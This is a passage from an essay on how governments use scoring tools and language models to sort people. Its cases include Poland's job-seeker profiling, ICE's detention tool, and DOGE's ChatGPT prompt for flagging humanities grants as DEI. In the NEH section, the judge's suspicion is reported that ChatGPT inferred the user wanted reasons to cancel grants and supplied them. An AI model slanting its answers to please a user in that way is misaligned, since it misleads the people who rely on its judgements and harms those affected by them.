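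In a second Dutch case, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to choose which students living away from home to check for fraud. The algorithm mainly picked out students with a migration background. A state commission on discrimination found that DUO had not looked hard enough for alternatives, according to Punt's *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude, adviseert staatscommissie* (2026). The commission wants the government to stop profiling people in this way and to check either a random sample or everyone. If the government does use profiling, the commission says it should first show that this is necessary and proportionate, and test for discriminatory effects.

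However, if DWP is right that its advances model is about three times as effective as random selection, an office that switched to random checks would need roughly three times as many reviews to find the same number of problems. Some governments might accept the extra reviews, and the commission points out that they would run less risk of paying for another recovery operation. But somebody has to compare the options and write down why they chose one, which Toeslagen and DUO apparently did not do properly.

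### Can the approver supply the missing facts?

A reasonable argument for human review is that a person can find out facts the model leaves out. Toeslagen's model had several dozen indicators, and an Austrian model for job-seekers used nine categories of data, so both left out a great deal. If Toeslagen's model selects a mother's application for review because her nursery is 40 kilometres away, a reviewer can phone her, learn that the nursery is next to her office and approve the application. This works because the missing fact answers the question the reviewer must decide, and the reviewer can obtain it and is allowed to act on it.

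Human review works less well when the reviewer does not know what the model has already taken into account. Toeslagen's reviewers could see an applicant's nationality on screen. Nationality had already raised the score, so a reviewer who took it as a slight warning sign would have unknowingly counted it twice. Another reviewer might have wanted to correct for the model's treatment of foreigners, but could not tell whether nationality had affected the score in that case.

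The selection can also change how a reviewer reads the facts. A reviewer who would put a missing payslip down to ordinary disorganisation in a randomly chosen file may see it as evidence of fraud in a file the system selected. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. DWP's officials should be less prone to this because they are not told which files the model picked. The 2024 study set out to establish whether staff in the Netherlands treated the model's selections more harshly than other files, which was still an open question at the time.

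Considering context at the review stage also does nothing for some people and helps others too late. A reviewer cannot help a parent whose application contains a costly mistake if a low score kept the application out of the queue. Even if reviewers had cleared every foreign parent the model wrongly selected, those parents would still have waited longer for their money.

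## Turning rules into scores and cut-offs

The cut-off determines how many people have to wait and how long a reviewer can spend on each of them. The following example is invented.

A benefits office has 10,000 claimants, 200 of whom receive money they do not qualify for (the true cases). A model scores everyone, and staff have 250 hours to review the people it flags. The managers are choosing between two cut-offs.

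| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 1,500 |
| True cases among them | 120 | 170 |
| Honest people flagged | 380 | 1,330 |
| True cases missed | 80 | 30 |
| True cases as a share of people flagged | 24% | 11% |
| Review time per file | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

The lower cut-off finds 50 more cases, but to reach them the office has to flag another 950 honest people, or 19 for each case. Let *b* be the benefit of finding a true case, *c* the harm of flagging an honest person, and *p* the probability that someone is a true case. Flagging that person does more good than harm if

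*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Among the 1,000 people whom only the lower cut-off flags, *p* averages 5%, so flagging them makes sense only if the benefit of finding a case, *b*, is more than 19 times the harm to an honest claimant, *c*. A data scientist can estimate *p*, but how *b* compares with *c* is a policy question, which a manager answers, perhaps without noticing, by picking a cut-off.

Reviewers must also recognise the true cases that reach them. Suppose they spot 90% with half an hour per file and 60% with ten minutes. They then catch 108 cases under the higher cut-off and 102 under the lower one, so lowering the cut-off puts 950 more honest people through a review and catches six fewer cases. Rushed reviewers probably also make more mistakes against honest claimants. If they wrongly refuse 2% of them with half an hour and 5% with ten minutes, wrongful refusals rise from about 8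 to about 67. Each refusal is recorded under a reviewer's name, but whoever chose the cut-off and the 250 hours did much to cause it.

Managers can also decide first how many people they have the resources to put in each group, then set the cut-offs to produce those numbers. The American hospital with the care programme did something similar when it used the 97th percentile. A quota is often sensible when places are scarce, but the resulting label describes how a person ranks against others. Officials in Poland nevertheless used quotas in a system that was supposed to identify what each unemployed person needed.

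### Twenty-four questions

In 2012 more than two million people in Poland were out of work. The year before, fewer than 13% of the unemployed had received any active help, such as training or subsidised work. The law gave priority to groups such as the long-term unemployed, but about 90% of the unemployed belonged to one of these groups, so in practice job centre staff chose whom to help. The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy could not tell them how to choose, because job centres answered to local government, but it could propose laws and develop the job centres' software. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses internal documents and interviews to reconstruct how the ministry did both.

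From 2014 the law divided the unemployed into three "profiles of assistance". Profile I was for people who seemed likely to find work easily, and mostly offered them job placement. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes, but could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile III, supposedly the furthest from a job, kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, but they had no right to the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them barely existed.

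The questionnaire had 24 questions for each person. The software answered eight of them, such as age, sex and education, from existing records, and a counsellor ticked answers to the other sixteen during an interview. Answers scored between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning lower "employability". The software added the points into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". It multiplied these by coefficients, compared the result with fixed boundaries and proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

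In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the scoring more simply, as a single total out of 155. Women received one point for being women. People with more than 22 points went into profile II, and those with more than 59 went into profile III.

One point could change a person's profile. A woman over 50 (5 points) who speaks no foreign language (7), has been out of work for two years (6) and registered mainly to get health insurance (4) would have 23 points if she scored nothing on the other questions, which would put her in profile II. A man with the same answers would have 22 and go into profile I. The extra point for being a woman helps her, because profile II offers more, but a woman with 60 points would lose nearly all chance of help because of it.

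### Where the questions departed from the law

Under the statute, help only had to be appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors to consider but set no weights, so that job centres could judge the importance of each factor case by case. The questionnaire replaced this judgement with fixed answers and points.

To assess a person's readiness to adapt to the labour market, one of the factors in the regulation, counsellors asked what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work. One possible answer was to work without a contract, although the Polish Labour Code requires a written one. Other answers included moving house, working abroad and commuting for more than an hour and a half, none of which the law required of unemployed people. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of the right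 attitude.

The questionnaire also penalised people for using their legal rights. Registering as unemployed brought free health insurance, and officials suspected many people registered only to get it. The ministry had tried to change this rule, but the finance ministry did not agree. The questionnaire gave 4 points to people who said they registered mainly for health insurance, and 8 to people who said they wanted a pre-retirement benefit. Some members of the design team told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur that they saw the algorithm as a way around a bad law that nobody could change at the time.

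### A formula fitted to a quota

The designers decided in advance how large each profile should be. They wanted 20% of the unemployed in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. An internal report justified this split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations" and the team's experience. If *S* is a person's final score and *a* and *b* are the two boundaries, the designers needed a formula that gave these shares in their pilot data:

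- *S* ≤ *a* for 20% of people
- *a* < *S* ≤ *b* for 60%
- *S* > *b* for 20%

They did not analyse how many people needed a lot of help and how many needed only a little. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that statisticians normally group similar people first and then see how large the groups are.

The ministry later changed the target to 15–70–15 without telling parliament or the public. It estimated in its own documents that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. They could end up in a different profile even if their skills, health and prospects had not changed.

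The actual shares matched neither target:

| Profile | First target | Second target | Actual share, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20% | 15% | about 2% |
| II | 60% | 70% | 63–68% |
| III | 20% | 15% | 29–35% |

The designers fitted the boundaries to data from the pilot, and later to five months of live data, so the boundaries would keep producing the planned shares only if later answers followed the same pattern. But about twice as many people as planned ended up in profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that being in this group may have made it hard for 300,000 to 400,000 people a year to get help.

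The points are also hard to defend. People lost more points for speaking no foreign language than for two years without work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the designers had adjusted the points to raise a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. Researchers usually want it above 0.7. After several rounds of changes, alpha for "readiness" rose from 0.395 to above 0.7, but the points no longer had to reflect how much each answer affected someone's chances of finding work.

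The method was designed to measure hidden traits, such as mathematical ability, that affect how people answer questions. Using it to measure "distance from the labour market" implied that a hidden trait determined people's age and where they lived. Most systems for profiling job-seekers, including Austria's, instead predict how likely someone is to stay out of work, so their makers can check the predictions against what happens.

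### The software came before the law

People often describe such systems as translations of law into code. In Poland, most of the code came first.

| Date | Algorithm | Law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Work begins | |
| January 2013 | First version, with answers and points | |
| July 2013 | Pilot starts in 24 job centres | Ministry publishes the draft statute |
| December 2013 | Team finishes the questionnaire and fits the formula to 20–60–20 | Ministry publishes the draft regulation |
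| March 2014 | | Parliament passes the statute |
| May 2014 | | Minister issues the regulation |
| 2015 | Ministry introduces the 15–70–15 version | |

One team member said the planned law was "top secret", so the team did some things "a bit in the dark". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that the algorithm probably shaped the legal criteria rather than the other way round.

The ministry's management and its labour market department ran the process. They brought in managers and front-line staff from eight job centres, and this team settled the questions, the answers and the initial points through discussion and brainstorming. A statistician joined only later, to make the questionnaire more reliable and adjust the formula to produce the shares already chosen.

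The ministry kept the questions and scoring secret, arguing that people would otherwise manipulate their results. The documents leaked, and in 2016 Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, won a court case for access to the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that some people did use the published rules to game their results. But secrecy also kept outsiders from objecting to the answer about working without a contract, or asking where the quotas came from.

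### Counsellors who rarely disagreed

Counsellors had to give a reason only if they changed the proposed profile, and the software then displayed a reminder that it recorded all such changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

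Sources give different figures for the override rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put it below 4%, AlgorithmWatch at just under 1%, and the ministry at 0.58%. The figures probably cover different periods, since the ministry's comes from the first half-year and AlgorithmWatch also relied on early statistics. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think overrides became more common later, so all three figures could be correct.

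A low override rate does not mean that counsellors agreed with the results they left unchanged. In a 2019 survey of one counsellor from each of 190 job centres, 33% said they usually or always left a profile as it was when it seemed wrong to them, and only 18% said they always corrected it. Automation bias may have played some part, but lack of time and the extra typing are simpler explanations, and AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) likewise attributes the way counsellors oversaw the tool to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

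Counsellors could also influence the result without overriding it, through the answers they ticked. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address put employers off. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), some clerks let the computer decide, others treated its result as one part of a wider assessment, and others adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations.

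The ministry nevertheless used counsellors' acceptance as evidence that the tool worked, without having tested whether the questionnaire measured employability. An internal report said the tool was doing its job because there had been no mass opposition from job-centre staff, and the ministry's documents noted how few profiles staff had corrected. Other passages show that the ministry knew staff avoided making corrections. It added a list of ready-made reasons to encourage them to change profiles they thought were wrong. But the argument was circular, because the system discouraged the objections whose absence was supposed to prove that it worked.

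### The case for uniform criteria

The ministry's main defence of the algorithm was that it made decisions less arbitrary. In 2015 it reported that applying the same criteria everywhere had significantly reduced the variation between staff. It reasonably complained that so many people had priority under the old system that the law gave little guidance in choosing between them. Critics said that staff tended to favour skilled applicants, who were easier to place. Common rules could make it less likely that two people in the same situation would be treated differently because they lived in different towns or met different counsellors.

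It is less clear that the algorithm achieved this. In the 2019 survey, 82% of counsellors said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61% said that at least half the time they came across situations the list of answers did not cover. The ministry may have reduced variation in the final decision, but counsellors still had to interpret what people told them before the software could calculate a score.

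Uniform rules can also repeat the same mistake in every town. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, which offered almost no help. Their placement there would have made sense if the profile had offered more. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

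### What the tribunal decided

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that it was unconstitutional (case K 53/16). Parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the system could use, but had left this to the minister's regulation. The tribunal noted that the questionnaire also changed the factors in the regulation, but its main objection was that a questionnaire is not a generally applicable law and so cannot set the rules for processing personal data.

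The ruling did not depend on the quotas or the points. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur argue that even if parliament had moved the list of data into the statute, the algorithm would still have differed from the law. The government instead abolished profiling, and the scheme ended in 2019.

### Who held the power?

In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computerisation was moving power from front-line officials to system-level bureaucrats. They compared the analysts and programmers who put a rule into software to legislators drafting the rule. But nobody elects the analysts and programmers, and politicians and courts may not know what they decided.

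The power of the people who turn a law into a formula depends partly on how specific the law is. A statute that specifies both a payment and the income below which it is due leaves a programmer fairly little to decide. The Polish law listed factors to consider but not how to weigh them, so whoever wrote the formula had a great deal of freedom.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry held most of this freedom and job-centre staff had a smaller role. The statistician had some discretion, but only after others had settled the main questions. The algorithm let the ministry shrink the priority group from about 90% of the unemployed to 60%, and later set it at 70%, without asking parliament to take help away from anyone. It also gave the ministry influence over local offices that the ministry could not command.

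They argue that such systems also let governments avoid blame for unpopular decisions. The Polish ministry presented the results as scientific, and a local counsellor confirmed each one. An unemployed person who got no help would have had little reason to suspect that officials in Warsaw had decided in advance how many people to put in each profile. Auditors, judges and the human rights commissioner eventually criticised the ministry's scheme, but by then it had operated for several years.

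This is one case, and it is unusually simple because the ministry's team wrote the questions themselves and could understand every step of the calculation. A ministry that buys a machine-learning model may have less control over it. The Dutch childcare model, for example, calculated its own thresholds. Bovens and Zouridis's argument may fit that situation better.

### When a recommendation disappears

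An organisation can also change what a tool can recommend without changing the approver's formal powers. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help its officers decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. According to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, officers ask dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more. The program then makes a recommendation, which the officer can accept or override.

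At first the tool could recommend release without payment, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a case in the Southern District of New York, the plaintiffs alleged that ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017. An analysis of ICE's data pointed to both changes. The earlier complaint quotes a news report in which an ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the release recommendation and said that staff could override the tool. NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, a summary by the civil liberties group that helped bring the case, says the program now recommends detention for everyone. This slightly overstates the change, because the tool could still refer cases to a supervisor.

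The data covered final decisions by ICE's New York office. "Low-risk" people here are those the tool rated as a low danger to the public and unlikely to flee.

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low-risk people: released | 40% | 3% |
| Low-risk people: bond set | 7% | 1% |
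| Low-risk people: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

ICE denied that it had a policy of refusing release. It told the court that a supervisory officer made the final decision after using the tool, and argued that this showed each decision was individual. It also said that most people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were missing their hearings. Judge Alvin Hellerstein was not persuaded, because ICE had not shown that either of these changed sharply around 2017. In 2020 he found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and ordered the New York office not to apply stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

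It is hard to say how much of the fall in releases was due to the tool. The New York office already detained more than half of low-risk people when the tool could still recommend releasing them. The plaintiffs also described the office's no-release policy as a separate change at about the same time. ICE used the tool nationwide, so a comparison with other offices could help separate the two effects. Still, removing the tool's option to recommend release probably made release less likely, because an officer who wanted to release a low-risk person could no longer do so by following the tool's recommendation.

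ICE settled the case in 2022 and agreed to consider releasing each person the settlement covered. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that the New York office was violating the settlement. Newsday reports that between March 2022 and February 2025 the office released people in only 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Hellerstein ordered ICE to work with them on a compliance plan and extended the monitoring. The settlement already required officers to document their assessment of each person, but release rates did not return to their earlier levels.

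By October 2026 the Trump administration had expanded immigration detention to unprecedented levels, according to Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* (2026). ICE still classifies detainees by risk. A January 2026 order in *Hernandez v. McElroy*, another case in the Southern District of New York, records the government's position that risk classification often affects where it holds people. The order does not name the tool, and it is unclear whether ICE has restored the option to recommend release.

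## Categories written as prompts for language models

Poland's labour ministry needed a team and a year and a half to produce its questionnaire. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lets one person create a category in minutes by typing a question. In 2025 the Trump administration used such questions to pick out humanities grants and veterans' health contracts it might cancel.

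### What the question replaces

A conventional classifier learns from labeled examples. A team that wants to detect hateful posts, for instance, has to write instructions, get people to label thousands of posts, and settle their disagreements about the hard ones. This work is slow, but it is how the team decides in practice what "hateful" means.

With a language model, nobody has to label anything. The label for a new text *x* is simply

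label = *M*(*q*, *x*)

where *M* is the model and *q* is the question. The user chooses *M* and *q*. Whatever *q* leaves out, the model fills in from patterns in the text it was trained on. If *q* contains a word with several meanings, the answer depends on which meaning the model applies, and it may not apply the same one to every text.

Writing categories as prompts lets a small office sort thousands of documents without hiring a data scientist. A manager or a judge can also read the prompt, whereas most people couldn't interpret a model's weights. But the labelled examples also served as a test. Without them, an office has no measured error rate and may not notice that it lacks one. It could still label a few hundred texts by hand and compare, as Yorke did with the questions to the Prime Minister, but the system doesn't require this check to produce answers.

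### How much the wording and the model matter

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured the problem for researchers who use language models to label texts, for example as polite, hateful or sceptical about climate change, and then use the labels to test hypotheses. "Hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model or prompt, intentionally or not. The researcher might find an effect that does not exist, miss a real one, or get its direction wrong. The table shows how often at least one available set-up led to a wrong conclusion, and how often at least one led to the right one.

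| Set-ups that count | Wrong conclusion possible | Right conclusion possible |
|---|---|---|
| Any model with any prompt | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Any top model with any prompt | 66.5% | 95.1% |
| A top model that gives the result with at least two prompts | 56.7% | 91.9% |
| A prompt that gives the result with at least two top models | 58.4% | 92.0% |

These figures do not measure how often a careful researcher goes wrong, because anyone who tries enough set-ups will probably find a bad one. Part of the improvement in the second row may come from having fewer set-ups to try. But the two columns overlap a great deal, so even with the top models, the same texts could often support a right or a wrong conclusion, depending on who chose the model and the prompt.

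This can happen even when overall accuracy is good. Yorke's set-ups were about equally accurate but would have sent very different shares of answers to a human reviewer.

A researcher can repeat the analysis with a second prompt and publish both results, but an office usually needs a single list. The people on that list cannot tell whether a slightly different prompt would have left them off.

### A question about "DEI"

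The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that has funded research, books, archives and exhibitions since 1965. Expert panels review applications, staff and a council of private citizens make recommendations, and the chairperson decides. An official with about twenty years at the agency could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, all because the recipient had broken the terms. In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients lost grants worth over $100 million in total.

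In her ruling of 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to piece together how this happened.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants made since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, joined the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality"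 and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then turned to grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

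Fox made most of the design choices in those few lines. "DEI" was the category, and "at all" set the cut-off about as low as it could go. The only information about each project was a short description in a spreadsheet. The character limit determined how much explanation anyone would see.

### How ChatGPT filled in the missing definition

ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to build an "inclusive" exhibition, for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

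McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT's explanation rested on the race, sex or other protected trait of the people a project was about. ChatGPT counted a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as DEI because it would recognise their contributions. It did not count a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, explaining that the programme focused on veterans.

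The next table applies three possible definitions of DEI to three of the grants. The definitions are invented for illustration, but a reasonable person might have any of them in mind.

| A project relates to DEI if it… | Chinese American veterans | Whaling museum | Edition of Roman laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs diversity training or sets hiring preferences | No | No | No |
| is about an American ethnic minority | Yes | No | No |
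| makes history or culture available to more people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *ChatGPT's answer* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the third definition matches all of ChatGPT's answers here, and it would cover nearly everything the NEH funds. Nobody had written down what the label was supposed to capture, so nobody could check its construct validity (whether it captured what it was named after).

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. This is possible, but ChatGPT answered no for some grants, and nobody seems to have tested the idea. Fox could have submitted the same descriptions with a more neutral question, or with one that asked why a project was *not* about DEI. If many answers had changed, he would have known that they depended on his wording.

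A better model might have avoided the sillier answers, but someone would still have had to choose between the first and second definitions, which give different results for the Chinese American veterans. That choice was a policy decision about what the president's order covered.

### How the chairman's name came to be on the letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for archives such as George Washington's papers.

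According to McMahon, DOGE marked 1,057 of the grants as DEI and ended them for that reason alone. The others were cancelled because the Biden administration had awarded them. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) attributes all of the more than 1,400 cancellations to ChatGPT's answers, which overstates the model's role.

McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and later testified that he did not think AI was a suitable tool for the job. He could see the explanations, though, and disagreed with several when lawyers showed them to him. He did not think DEI covered a plan to digitise African American newspapers from California, or one to digitise books with movable flaps. He said the same of a Holocaust education programme at a Catholic university and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans after the Civil War.

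He also objected at the time, writing to Fox on 1 April 2025 that funding should continue wherever the explanation showed that a project had no DEI component. But in the same email he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

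DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, and Fox sent them from an email address outside the agency's system. Each letter ended with McDonald's typed signature. He testified that he had not typed it and presumed that DOGE had, though he had allowed DOGE to use his name.

The version McMahon quotes said that recipients' grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It gave McDonald's address for urgent questions, but he did not know how DOGE had produced its reasons.

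McDonald's own staff had begun sorting the grants. He testified that "we wanted to start afresh" after the Biden years, and he maintained that he had made the final decision. McMahon did not believe that he had, partly because he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. She called his signature a "fig leaf" for a decision that DOGE had made.

### Whose classifications were they?

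McMahon ruled against the government without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing recipients for viewpoints the government disliked, and that they discriminated by race, religion, sex and other protected traits. She also held that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants.

The government argued that it need not fund every kind of speech and that an elected president may change what public money supports. It defended the cancellations as a way to reward merit and reduce waste. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set new priorities for future grants. But the NEH had already awarded these grants, and Congress had specifically told it to support work on minority and tribal cultures. She also found no evidence that anyone had compared the projects' merit before cancelling them.

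The government's position was that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context in the descriptions, and Fox called its answers an intermediary step. That defence depends on Fox having then decided on each grant himself. But neither he nor the government could name a grant for which he had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and kept the funding. When lawyers asked him about the Colfax documentary, he agreed with the label because the film was "focused on a singular race".

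McMahon attributed the classifications to the government because DOGE's staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and had then adopted the answers as their own grounds for cancelling grants. She concluded that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes", and that the government could not treat ChatGPT as an independent actor that had come between it and the harm.

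Because the officials had done both, the case does not settle whether either would be enough alone. For example, an agency might buy a tool whose maker wrote the prompt, then follow its answers. The ruling also leaves open how the law would treat a private employer or software vendor, since the constitutional rules the judge applied bind the government.

A careful reviewer with the power to refuse could have saved the grants for the whaling museum and the Roman laws. But McMahon held that the labels' accuracy did not matter, because the government was not allowed to cancel grants for expressing a disfavoured viewpoint. With a precise definition of DEI and a flawless model, the list of cancelled grants would have been more consistent, but the cancellations would still have been unlawful for the same reason.

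The same is true of the signature. If McDonald had made the decisions himself, the objection that DOGE lacked legal power would have been much weaker. The constitutional objections would have remained, because the Constitution also binds an agency's chairman.

Ascher concludes that language models are tools, and adds that DOGE's exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually direct evidence of discrimination. Managers who prefer certain kinds of people or projects seldom write the preference down, but in this case DOGE's question and ChatGPT's answers were in a spreadsheet.

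But outsiders had to sue to see it. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more, including material on the use of ChatGPT, only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

### After the ruling

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. Her order covers all the affected recipients, but it does not require the government to pay them immediately. Recipients who want to enforce a contractual right to payment have to go to the Court of Federal Claims.

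The government had argued that the whole dispute belonged there. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* reports that it made a similar argument to a federal appeals court in Boston in its dispute with Harvard. If higher courts accept the argument, they could overturn rulings like McMahon's without deciding that she was wrong about ChatGPT.

The higher courts have not yet settled the question. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*, a similar case from the western states, which left in place an order that protects grants cancelled under the president's directives on DEI. According to The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026), another appeals court had lifted an order against the same directives, and the answer is likely to vary from case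 to case until the Supreme Court takes one. An appeal against McMahon's ruling would go to the federal appeals court in New York, which does not have to follow either of the other appeals courts.

### The "munchable" contracts

DOGE also used a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged, and interviewed the engineer who wrote the code.

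Sahil Lavingia was a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of his tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if it classified them as ones the department could do without, and he instructed it in the prompt to spare those involving "direct patient care".

As with "DEI", the problem was what the prompt left out. Lavingia did not explain how the VA works, which contracts are essential or which federal law requires. Hospitals also depend on much work that is not direct patient care, such as maintaining equipment. The model received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and it labelled a core part of the department's purchasing system "munchable".

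The tool also invented contract values, listing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia had used old, cheap models that were available through the department, so a newer one would probably make fewer such errors. Experts told ProPublica that he could also have avoided them by taking the values from public databases.

Lavingia admitted that the code had flaws and said he would never recommend that anyone run it and simply follow its output. He said he had given VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, that they had corrected the errors, and that nobody had cancelled a contract "without human review". The department's press secretary likewise said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times before any decision to cancel or reduce it.

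The VA also had a practical reason to use some kind of software. The president had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and Lavingia said the VA had 90,000 contracts (the department said 76,000). Nobody could have read them all in that time, so the department would have missed the deadline without a crude first sort.

The numbers are compatible with real review by staff. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department said it had cancelled nearly 600 in total, so at least 1,400 of the flagged contracts were still running. Staff may have reviewed these and kept them, or may not have reached them yet. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancellations of flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

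It is harder to tell how thorough the reviews were. DOGE had been naming contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to defend one. An internal email from that period limited the justification to 255 characters. If similar limits still applied after he arrived, a reviewer could easily have corrected a wrong price but would have struggled to explain why a hospital needs a service that involves no contact with patients.

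Lavingia was more open about his category than Fox was. In late March he published a version of the code online, and contractors who read it wrote to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. They could now see how the tool selected contracts, but many people inside the department told ProPublica they still could not tell who made the final decision to cancel one.

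## What the approver can see, change and catch

Tight limits on time and space, like those at the Department of Veterans Affairs, affect how much an approver can correct. Somebody chooses which cases reach a person, what the screen shows, how long the person has, which answers they can give, and whether refusing takes more work than agreeing.

### Cases no approver sees

Organisations often use a score to triage cases, which means deciding which ones a person should look at. Binns and Veale (2021) point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that triage can leave some people with a fully automated decision even where human input is generally adequate. An early automated step can also rule out a result before any person gets involved. According to the Jotwell review of their article, earlier steps shape the options open to whoever makes the final decision, so looking only at that decision misses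 much of what matters.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found signs of this in hiring. Its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. In one common arrangement, a recruiter sets weights for qualities such as adaptability, software scores the applicants, and a hiring manager views the scores on a dashboard and picks people for the next stage. Employers argued that this was meaningful human involvement, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers. The employers volunteered to take part and the ICO did not audit them, so the practice may be more or less common elsewhere.

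Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software scores their applications, and a manager reads the 100 with the highest scores and invites 20 people to interview. She rejects 80 of the 100 applicants the software selected, so she does more than approve its choices. But nobody reads the applications of the other 900, who make up 92% of the 980 unsuccessful applicants. The employer also has no way of learning how many of those 900 would have been good at the job.

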